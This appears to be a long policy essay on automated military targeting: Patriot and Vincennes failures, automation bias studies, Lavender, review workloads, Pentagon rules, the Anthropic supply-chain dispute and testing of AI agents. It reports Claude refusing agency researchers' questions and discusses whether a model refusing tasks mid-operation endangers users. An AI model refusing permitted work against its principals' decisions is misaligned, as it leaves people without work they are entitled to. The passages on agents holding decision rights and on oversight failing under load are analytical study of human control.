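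Commanders responded by keeping their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but a person would have to check again before any launch. In April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

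An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had given the order to fire without realising it but could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The automation also had some success. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had certainly destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. Its operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never managed to launch. After the second loss, the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That prevented a third accident, but it also left the crews too little time to stop many missiles, though luckily no more came.

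The Vincennes case seems to justify more trust in machines and the Patriot case less, so neither supports a general rule about whether people or machines are more reliable. Both failures had an earlier cause, which was that people used terms chosen for one setting in another. In the Gulf they treated an airfield shared with civilian aircraft as an enemy base, and in Iraq they prepared for heavy missile attacks.

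### When two automated sides meet

So far only one side's machine has acted on its own. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology executive, used the term "hyperwar" for conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so each cycle takes almost no time. White fears that two forces fighting this way could slide into a "flash war", in which a sensor fault leads one side's machines to act pre-emptively and the other side's machines to respond before any leader knows a crisis has begun.

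This can happen even if each side's rule looks restrained. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats. The northern boats answer each shot with two, and the southern boats fire back four shots for every ten they receive. The southern boats fire ten shots by mistake. The north replies with 20, the south with 8, the north with 16, and the exchange dies down. Now suppose the southern navy raises its setting from four shots to six for every ten received. After the same mistake, the replies are 20, 12, 24 and about 14, and each side's replies keep growing until one side runs out of ammunition.

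The southern boats still fire fewer shots than they receive, so their commander could honestly call the new rule cautious. But whether the exchange grows depends on the product of the two navies' rates. With a southern rate of 0.4, the product is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the exchange shrinks. At 0.6, it is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the exchange grows. Neither navy can calculate this product, because each keeps its rule secret from the other.

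White's analogy is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. He blames competing high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second. The official inquiry's more useful explanation starts with a mutual fund's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, with instructions to keep pace with trading volume regardless of price or time. With every program following its owner's instructions, high-frequency traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

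The crash slowed when the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. An exchange can stop buyers and sellers at once, and officials later cancelled many of the worst trades. No third party can stop two hostile navies in this way, and nobody can undo a missile strike, so the analogy understates the danger of war in that respect.

In another respect, the comparison with automated trading exaggerates the danger. Trading programs constantly react to each other, while many automated defences react only to something about to hit them. Two ships with Phalanx switched on can sail near each other all day without firing. The risk becomes serious when one side's automatic action, such as sending an armed drone forward or locking on a targeting radar, meets the other side's condition for attack. Governments could tell each other which actions they never automate, and each could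 then exclude those actions from its own triggers. They would not have to reveal their thresholds.

### Terms an officer can answer for

An officer who authorises fire in advance must meet the five conditions of responsibility when she sets the terms, because she may have no time to meet them later. US Department of Defense policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't specify what levels are appropriate. Advance authorisation can preserve her responsibility, but only if the terms are fairly strict.

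The task should be narrow enough for the commander to describe every type of target the machine may attack. "Sea-skimming missiles closing on this ship" meets this standard, but "threats to the task group" is too broad. Within such a narrow task, the need for speed can justify considerable autonomy. Even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people trying to approve each shot would be overwhelmed.

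She also has to know the setting, including roughly how many harmless things will look like targets. In an unfamiliar setting, she no longer knows how likely an alarm is to indicate a real target, even if she has used the same machine for years.

The authorisation should expire because circumstances change. Suppose a captain authorises automatic fire at six in the morning, in open water, and expects to enter a shipping lane at two in the afternoon. The authorisation could end at noon or when the ship crosses a set line on the chart, whichever comes first. After that, somebody has to check the airline timetable and renew it. Without an expiry, the next captain may inherit an authorisation that nobody on board remembers giving.

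A machine needs a safe default for when its assessment is uncertain or it loses contact with its operators. White suggests defensive measures or "silent standby", which suits an armed drone that can return home. Standby suits a ship's last defence less well, because failing to fire at a real missile may kill the crew. The captain has to decide which mistake to risk for each kind of approaching object. She might let the gun fire at anything that flies like a missile but make it hold fire whenever the speed or height would also fit an airliner.

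Lastly, the commander needs a working stop control. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from a US defence university, calls for intervention that is immediate and accessible, with warning signals that leave time to respond before the harm occurs. The crew should therefore measure how long it takes to stop the weapon in practice. If a sailor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, but the gun fires after three, there is not really a human on the loop. The standby order in Iraq failed for a different reason, because releasing the stop also gave the command to fire. Preparing a weapon and firing it should take two separate actions, and everyone with access to either should know what mode the system is in.

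A limit on the number of shots can help if nobody reacts in time. The captain could authorise two interceptors and require a person's approval for the third. That limit might be too low against a large attack, so she would have to raise it beforehand. But if her rule turns out to be wrong, the ship will have fired only two missiles at the wrong target.

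## Making human approval a real decision

Most attacks unfold more slowly than a missile's approach to a ship, and for these, armed forces usually have the machine recommend a target and wait for a person to approve it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports September testimony to Congress that this may not be enough to keep people in control. If an officer approves every target the software recommends, her approval delays the strikes by a few seconds and puts her name on them, but it doesn't change which buildings are hit.

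Her approval is a real decision only if she would probably have refused a wrong target. Whether she would have refused depends on how people behave once a machine has given an answer, and on how many answers it gives them.

### Why people click

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. A user makes an error of commission by following bad advice, and an error of omission by doing nothing because the machine raised no alert. An approval button can help only with errors of commission, because without an alert the user has nothing to approve.

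Psychologists have known for decades that relying on a computer aid can lead people into errors. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had people monitor a simulated flight and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events the aid didn't flag and followed its advice even when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

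A more accurate machine can make this worse. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Rare errors are also harder to see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

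Fatigue adds to the problem, since a targeting shift can last twelve hours. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar duty by having people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of the jumps within half an hour.

People also lose skills they don't use. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators the hard cases but takes away the practice that would prepare them. This may have happened to doctors in a 2025 Polish study. After their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28%. The study wasn't randomized, so something else may explain part of the drop.

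A long queue can also weaken human approval. Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) observes that a high tempo favours supervising a system over validating each of its actions. Suppose an officer has sixty files waiting, and approving one takes a click while refusing one takes a written explanation and a telephone call to a colonel who wants the strike. The officer may approve most of them even without trusting the machine.

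A headquarters that wants an officer to take the decision seriously should have the system attack only if she approves. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If the system attacks unless somebody objects, an officer who stays silent may feel less responsible than one who pressed a button to approve the attack.

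The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice. An air-defence officer who has sat through three false alarms may ignore the fourth, which is real. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as a case of aversion, though the crew seem to have misread the ship's data more than they rejected it. Distrust therefore doesn't solve automation bias. An officer who refused every target would never approve a wrong one, but her review would serve no purpose.

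### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested future officers for both mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed their survey. A course director had invited 529 by email, and participants earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and consisted of the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

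Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds each and some features were partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer.

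The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants in a control condition got no advice. The researchers measured the two mistakes using only the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could see the right answer.

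| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row gives the study's main result, but its percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The third row is more useful to a commander, who wants to know what happens when the machine is wrong. Its figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

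The true rate of algorithm aversion is probably well below what the counts suggest, although Kahn and colleagues read the last row as strong aversion in both groups. About half the advice was correct, so roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have carried correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as rejections, but in many of these the cadet had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

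It made hardly any difference whether cadets were told the adviser was a human or an algorithm, but they changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it was well tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions had been informative. But the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they couldn't check. Officers who get the same claim from a supplier should ask for the test results.

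### What it implies for training

The cadets study military technology and decision-making, and West Point teaches all of them to work with AI. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its cadets, and they differ from the public in how seriously they take a military exercise and when they took the survey. In the statistical model, participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice, so general lessons about AI may not be what protected the cadets.

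A little knowledge of AI may even do harm. In the full 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a modest background in AI tended to trust it too much, while those with the most experience were better calibrated. An academy could test whether a type of training helps by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a class. Practice at finding errors in real target files seems a better candidate than a lecture on neural networks.

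Earlier research on the military mostly measured attitudes. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets in 2024, and Lushenko ran an experiment on trust within the US military in 2025. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. That caution is encouraging, but a cautious officer can still approve whatever a system recommends at four in the morning. Kahn and colleagues say their own study provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

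The experiment also made independent judgement easier than it would be in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer using a targeting platform generally sees the machine's label first. The study therefore measured how readily people abandon a judgement they have already made, but could not measure whether they would have made one at all if they had seen the machine's answer first. The AI was wrong half the time, which gave attentive participants much more reason to stay alert than they would have with a system that is wrong three times in a hundred.

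### Lavender

The best-known allegation that approval had become a formality concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and handled dozens a day. Officers reportedly checked mainly that the target was a man.

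According to the same report, the army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Checking that the target is male would reveal the error if the software had confused a woman with her brother, but not if it had marked a policeman or an aid worker with a militant's name.

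The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people approved for attack, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it used no AI to identify terrorists. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders would accept.

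The approval logs could settle the argument quickly, but no outsider has seen them. The officers are anonymous, the army has an interest in denying the story, and practice may have varied between units and from week to week. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, responsibility moves up the chain of command to whoever accepted the error rate, and a reviewer who confirms that each name meets the commanders' standard will also approve the names that are errors.

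### Authority without understanding

More time would not have helped an officer who could see only a name and a score. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. It is a white paper from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research body in Germany that advises NATO. The centre sent it to all NATO commands in March 2026 but states that it does not represent NATO policy.

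The handbook distinguishes transparency from explainability, which suppliers tend to blur. Transparency is access to a system's workings, such as its code and training data, while explainability means giving a reason that a person can follow. An officer gains almost nothing from access to a model with billions of parameters. But if the system shows that it rated a road dangerous because the road passes three recent ambush sites, she can compare that reason with what she knows, perhaps that engineers cleared the road yesterday.

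Without either, Chochtoulas and colleagues expect people to rely on the system too little or too much, and nobody can tell whether its recommendations fit the commander's intent. The officer still has full authority to approve a recommendation but no grounds for deciding whether she should.

Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. "Launcher, because of the long cylinder" could mislead the officer, because a water tanker has a long cylinder too. Chochtoulas and colleagues call for screens that stress uncertainty and make users deliberate. A better explanation for the officer would be "long cylinder visible; no image after 05:40; water tanker not ruled out".

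### A review budget

Even a well-informed reviewer can only read so fast. For any headquarters, the time available is:

minutes per target = 60 × reviewers × hours ÷ targets

Suppose ten reviewers work a twelve-hour shift and the software sends them 1,000 targets. If nobody takes a break, they have 10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes per target. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can check 240 of the targets.

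Suppose also that 30 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and that reviewers catch a fifth of the wrong targets they check for 7.2 minutes and four-fifths of those they check properly. A hurried review of all 1,000 would then leave 24 wrong targets, compared with 6 after a proper review.

The headquarters has other choices. In the table, reviewers never reject a correct target, and the 240 are a random selection.

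| Policy | Reviewers needed | Targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 for 7.2 minutes | 10 | 994 | 24 |
| Check 240 properly, approve the other 760 unchecked | 10 | 994 | 24 |
| Check 240 properly, hold the other 760 | 10 | 234 | 1 or 2 |
| Check all 1,000 properly | 42 | 976 | 6 |

In the second row, the reviewers work carefully and catch four-fifths of the errors in the files they review, but those files contain only about 7 of the 30 errors. The result is as bad as a hurried check of every file. Reviewing each file more carefully saves hardly anyone if the headquarters also attacks the targets that nobody reviewed.

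Reviewers can do better by choosing which files to read. Suppose the oldest records and the buildings nearest to homes contain 20 of the 30 errors, and all of those files fit within the 240. A proper check would catch 16, leaving 14 wrong targets in an attack on everything else. This is a large improvement for the same amount of reading, but 14 is still far more than the one or two that remain if the other 760 wait.

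The bottom row shows that keeping the speed would require 42 trained reviewers where the headquarters had ten, so a programme that promised to save staff would have to hire more. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western forces cannot keep their present standard of human oversight at machine speed and should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. The arithmetic supports the first claim. For the redesign, the article calls for allied governments to agree now which judgements must stay human. They would also have to set how many minutes each judgement gets, or ten reviewers will again face 1,000 files.

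### What the remedies cost

Most proposals for improving review take some of the same 7,200 minutes. These are rough estimates of the time each would take at a headquarters that already gives each file a 30-minute check.

| Addition | Assumed cost | Real targets checked per shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 240 |
| Reviewer records her own judgement first | 5 minutes per file | 205 |
| Planted errors | 1 file in 20 is false | 228 |
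| Mandatory pause | 2 minutes per file | 225 |
| Manual reconstruction | 10 targets, 3 hours each | 190, including those 10 |
| All four | | about 148 |

**Own judgement first.** The reviewer looks at the image and writes down what she sees before the software shows its label, so she has her own opinion to compare with the machine's, as the cadets did. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this and other ways of forcing people to think, and found that they reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. Participants also liked these designs less, so an armed force that chooses software by asking its users may well remove the feature. This method also doesn't help a reviewer whose only evidence is the machine's summary.

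A targeting cell could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting false files among the real ones. Airports already insert false images of guns and knives into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and see who notices. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted files, their true catch rate for errors of that type is probably between 66% and 90%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers notice them. A false file that a reviewer misses could become a real order, so the software must block it after the reviewer's decision, and somebody other than the reviewers must test the block. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a cell that is good at spotting mislabelled lorries may still miss an out-of-date record like the one for the school at Minab.

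Mandatory pauses are easy to add, but they don't ensure that an officer reviews the evidence. If the "approve" button is disabled for two minutes, a tired officer can simply wait. A pause works better if the officer has to complete a check during it, such as entering the date of the newest image. A ship's last defence against missiles should not include a pause, because there is too little time to respond.

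In manual reconstruction, a small team picks a few targets at random each shift and builds the case for each from the original sources, without the machine's labels or ranking. Reviewers take turns on the team so that they all keep the skill. The team's work also gives an independent estimate of how often the machine is wrong, which approvals alone cannot provide. Manual reconstruction takes more staff time than any other measure in the table, and a busy commander will cancel it first.

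A cap on volume bars the headquarters from attacking more targets than its reviewers can check properly, here 240 or fewer. The cap takes no reviewer time, but some launchers will move before anyone reads their files, and people may die as a result. A commander under pressure can also evade the cap by declaring that a proper check now takes ten minutes, which raises the limit to 720. Someone who is not judged by the number of strikes should therefore set the length of the check, using catch rates from planted errors.

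Even so, the cap should come first, because the other remedies depend on it. With 1,000 files and no cap, a reviewer who has to record her own judgement, sit through a pause and enter a date will spend most of her 7.2 minutes on procedure.

### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano's proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), combines several safeguards. It sets out five levels of autonomy, from software that collects data to systems that adapt and act on their own, and specifies the human effort each requires. A person must interpret and validate the output of an assistive system. A system that carries out limited tasks under supervision must have set points for intervention and compulsory reviews, because passive monitoring is not enough. At the highest level, the human work is testing the system beforehand and setting limits in doctrine.

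For human approval to be a real decision, a system has to pause for human review when an operation crosses a defined escalation threshold, produce outputs that people can understand, and keep logs that others can audit. Commanders can require more human involvement when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short.

The proposal is strongest in treating approval as a particular kind of work that changes with the machine. Its weakest part is the rule for adjusting autonomy, because the two reasons for adjusting it, risk and urgency, often apply together. A strike on a launcher in a crowded district is both risky and urgent, and a commander in a hurry will notice the urgency more easily. Annett and Giordano do not say which should take priority or how many checkpoints a staff can handle, and they report no trial.

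Annett and Giordano's later article, *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), moves further from individual approvals. It proposes building the commander's intent and limits into the software, where they would apply continuously, instead of relying on occasional human intervention. A rule that blocks any target without a recent image is not affected by fatigue, and it could save reviewers many hours. But a rule can only block what its writers foresaw, so a headquarters would still need people to look for other errors and to review the rules as carefully as the targets.

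### Signs of failing review

Without sitting with the reviewers, a commander can tell whether they are really deciding by checking whether they refuse about as many targets as they should. A near-total approval rate is the simplest sign that they aren't deciding, but it is easy to misread. If 97% of the machine's targets are correct, perfect reviewers would approve 97%.

Suppose manual reconstruction shows that 3% of targets are wrong, and reviewers are supposed to catch four-fifths of these. They should then refuse about 24 in every 1,000 targets. A shift that reviews 50 targets would approve all of them about 30% of the time by chance, so one such shift is no cause for alarm. Chance could not plausibly explain a month with 1,000 approvals and no refusals.

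A lack of recorded refusals can also mean that reviewers are refusing informally. They may send doubtful files back for "more information", or ask a friend in the intelligence section to quietly withdraw the target. These reviewers are doing their job, but the next shift learns nothing from it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that each unit have a responsible-AI officer who documents software flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. That officer should also track what happens to refusals, because reviewers will soon stop refusing if the same colonel overturns nine out of ten.

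Shrinking review times are the third thing to watch. If the typical time falls from 25 minutes to 12 over a month, the reviewers may have become good at the work, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Planted errors can show which, because skilled reviewers will still catch them. No such test is needed when the time is too short for reading. Most people take well over a minute to read a 400-word summary, so an officer who approves one after 20 seconds has not read it. The log may also show that she never opened the image.

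None of these figures should become a goal. If a commander announces that healthy teams refuse 2.4% of their files, teams will refuse 2.4%, rejecting good files when they haven't found enough bad ones. The catch rate on planted errors is harder to fake, as long as reviewers don't know which files are false. When it drops, the quickest remedy is to send them fewer targets to review.

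## Assigning responsibility and keeping the record

An officer who reviews targets rarely decides how many she gets. Her commander sets the pace, a supplier built the model, and another unit keeps the database. If a strike goes wrong, an inquiry has to work out which of them should have prevented it, and that is much easier if somebody wrote down their duties beforehand. The official rules in force in December 2026 set out these duties mainly for weapons, and in far less detail for software that suggests targets to people.

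### What the rules cover

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank the candidates. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies, but semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need this approval.

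The directive therefore barely touches decision support. It covers a target-recognition model inside an armed drone, but Maven is not a weapon, and an officer selects from the targets it suggests. A rule about autonomous weapons would not have made anyone check the age of the imagery behind the Minab strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing categories, which people often confuse. One middle course would be to cover any software that nominates or ranks targets, since extending senior review to every database that feeds a strike would overwhelm the reviewers.

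On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public.

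Targeting doctrine does cover decision support. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised that doctrine in April without publishing it. In the new text, the Pentagon expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns future systems and the official was describing current practice. But the official did not explain which decisions are critical, and adding a building to a target list may not count as one.

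NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI apply to decision support as well as weapons. They call for human responsibility and traceable systems, but leave each country to decide who is responsible for a particular setting. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning autonomous weapons that have five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to exceed human expectations. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to be banned, so one that people could switch off would remain legal.

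Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification and covers only the final decision. A president could honour it while acting on a machine's warning that nobody had checked, as Soviet leaders might have done if Petrov had passed on his alarm as genuine. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 was better because it promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it.

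Treaty talks have produced little that is binding. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a five-day conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. They decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any one of the 128 parties can block a decision.

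The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, since a group of government experts may recommend one. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross was disappointed and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Even a strong treaty might not cover Maven, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The ordinary law of war, including the duty to verify targets, applies with or without a treaty.

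### A supplier draws a line

Suppliers can also try to set limits through their contracts. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this, and the Pentagon barred its products.

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and that the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March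 he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that commanders cannot depend on a tool if its maker decides which jobs it will do. The law firm Steptoe's article *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. This is a strong point about authority, since a software company has no authority to command military forces.

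Anthropic objected that the military could use its products for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones, and argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out. The best argument for its position is that a supplier can find out things about its model that a buyer can't, and a limit written into the contract gives the buyer fair warning. The Pentagon could then buy from someone else, although it also worried that its contractors might still build Claude into their own products. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former national security officials warned that companies can't keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

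The courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson,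 wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the ban on Claude in Pentagon work stands.

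The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The court opinion describes two narrower prohibitions, and Manson told Hendrix that American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. Michael may have been simplifying, or thinking of other terms. An officer cannot plan around a limit if the buyer and the seller disagree about what it is.

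Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also rule out directing autonomous weapons and making "high-stakes automated decisions". The company's public summary doesn't make clear whether ranking targets for an officer to approve counts as such a decision, or why the Pentagon accepted these limits after rejecting Anthropic's.

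### Who answers for what

For each part of a strike, someone who had the authority and knowledge to prevent a failure there should answer for it. This is one workable way to divide responsibility.

| Part | Who should answer | What they should be able to show | What others may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | The unit that owns the record | Its source and the date of the newest observation | That the software flags old records |
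| Model | The supplier, for describing it honestly; the official who accepted it, for testing it | Error rates for this version in similar conditions | That an update behaves like the old version |
| Threshold | The commander who approved the setting | The false alarms and misses to expect from it | That it is a technical matter for engineers |
| Approval | The officer who approved the target | What she saw and what she checked | That earlier reviewers confirmed what the building is |
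| Order | The commander who ordered the attack | Why it was lawful and what precautions they took | That the approval settled the legal questions |
| Launch | The crew and its officer | That the order was valid and the coordinates matched | That the crew could judge the target |

Contracts and users' expectations differ in the last column. At Minab, some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, while Palantir considered the data someone else's responsibility. Even a contract that assigns this responsibility clearly may not help the officer at the screen, who has probably never read it. She needs a plain-language page listing what the software checks, what it doesn't, and which tasks it won't perform.

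Before a strike, a headquarters can check whether users understand what its software does. It could ask twenty users whether the software compares the dates of images. If twelve say yes but the software doesn't compare them, the headquarters has found a misunderstanding that no test of the software would reveal.

### Testing an agent before use

Duties are harder to assign when nobody knows in advance which steps the software will take. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how much confidence such tests can justify.

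Richard and colleagues conclude that established test methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. These methods rely on four assumptions: testers can put bounds on the system's behaviour, that behaviour will stay the same after the test, parts that work separately will work together, and a person can supervise the result. Agents weaken all four. Testers can therefore follow every procedure and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. Richard and colleagues reviewed methods and interviewed experts but did not test an agent, so their paper can't show how often agents fail.

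Suppose an officer asks an agent what a certain building is. The agent can search the target database, the satellite archive, recent drone video and a public map. It finds an entry in the database and stops. On a human staff, somebody is responsible for deciding which sources to consult and when to stop looking, and investigators can ask that person why. Here the agent made both decisions. Specialists in command and control call the authority to settle a question a "decision right". The agent holds two such rights, even if it has no authority to approve a target.

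Two agents can get the same accuracy score even if only one of them checks for outdated information. Suppose testers ask about 200 buildings, 10 of which have changed use since their database entries were written. An agent that reads only the database gets the other 190 right and scores 95%, but it is wrong about every building that has changed use, as the Minab school had. A second agent that always opens the newest image but misreads one in twenty also scores 95%.

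Richard and colleagues therefore treat the whole trajectory, the sequence of searches, tool calls and handovers that produced the answer, as what should be tested. Small errors are also more likely to spoil the result when the trajectory is long. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any one error spoils the result, about 67% of runs will come out right.

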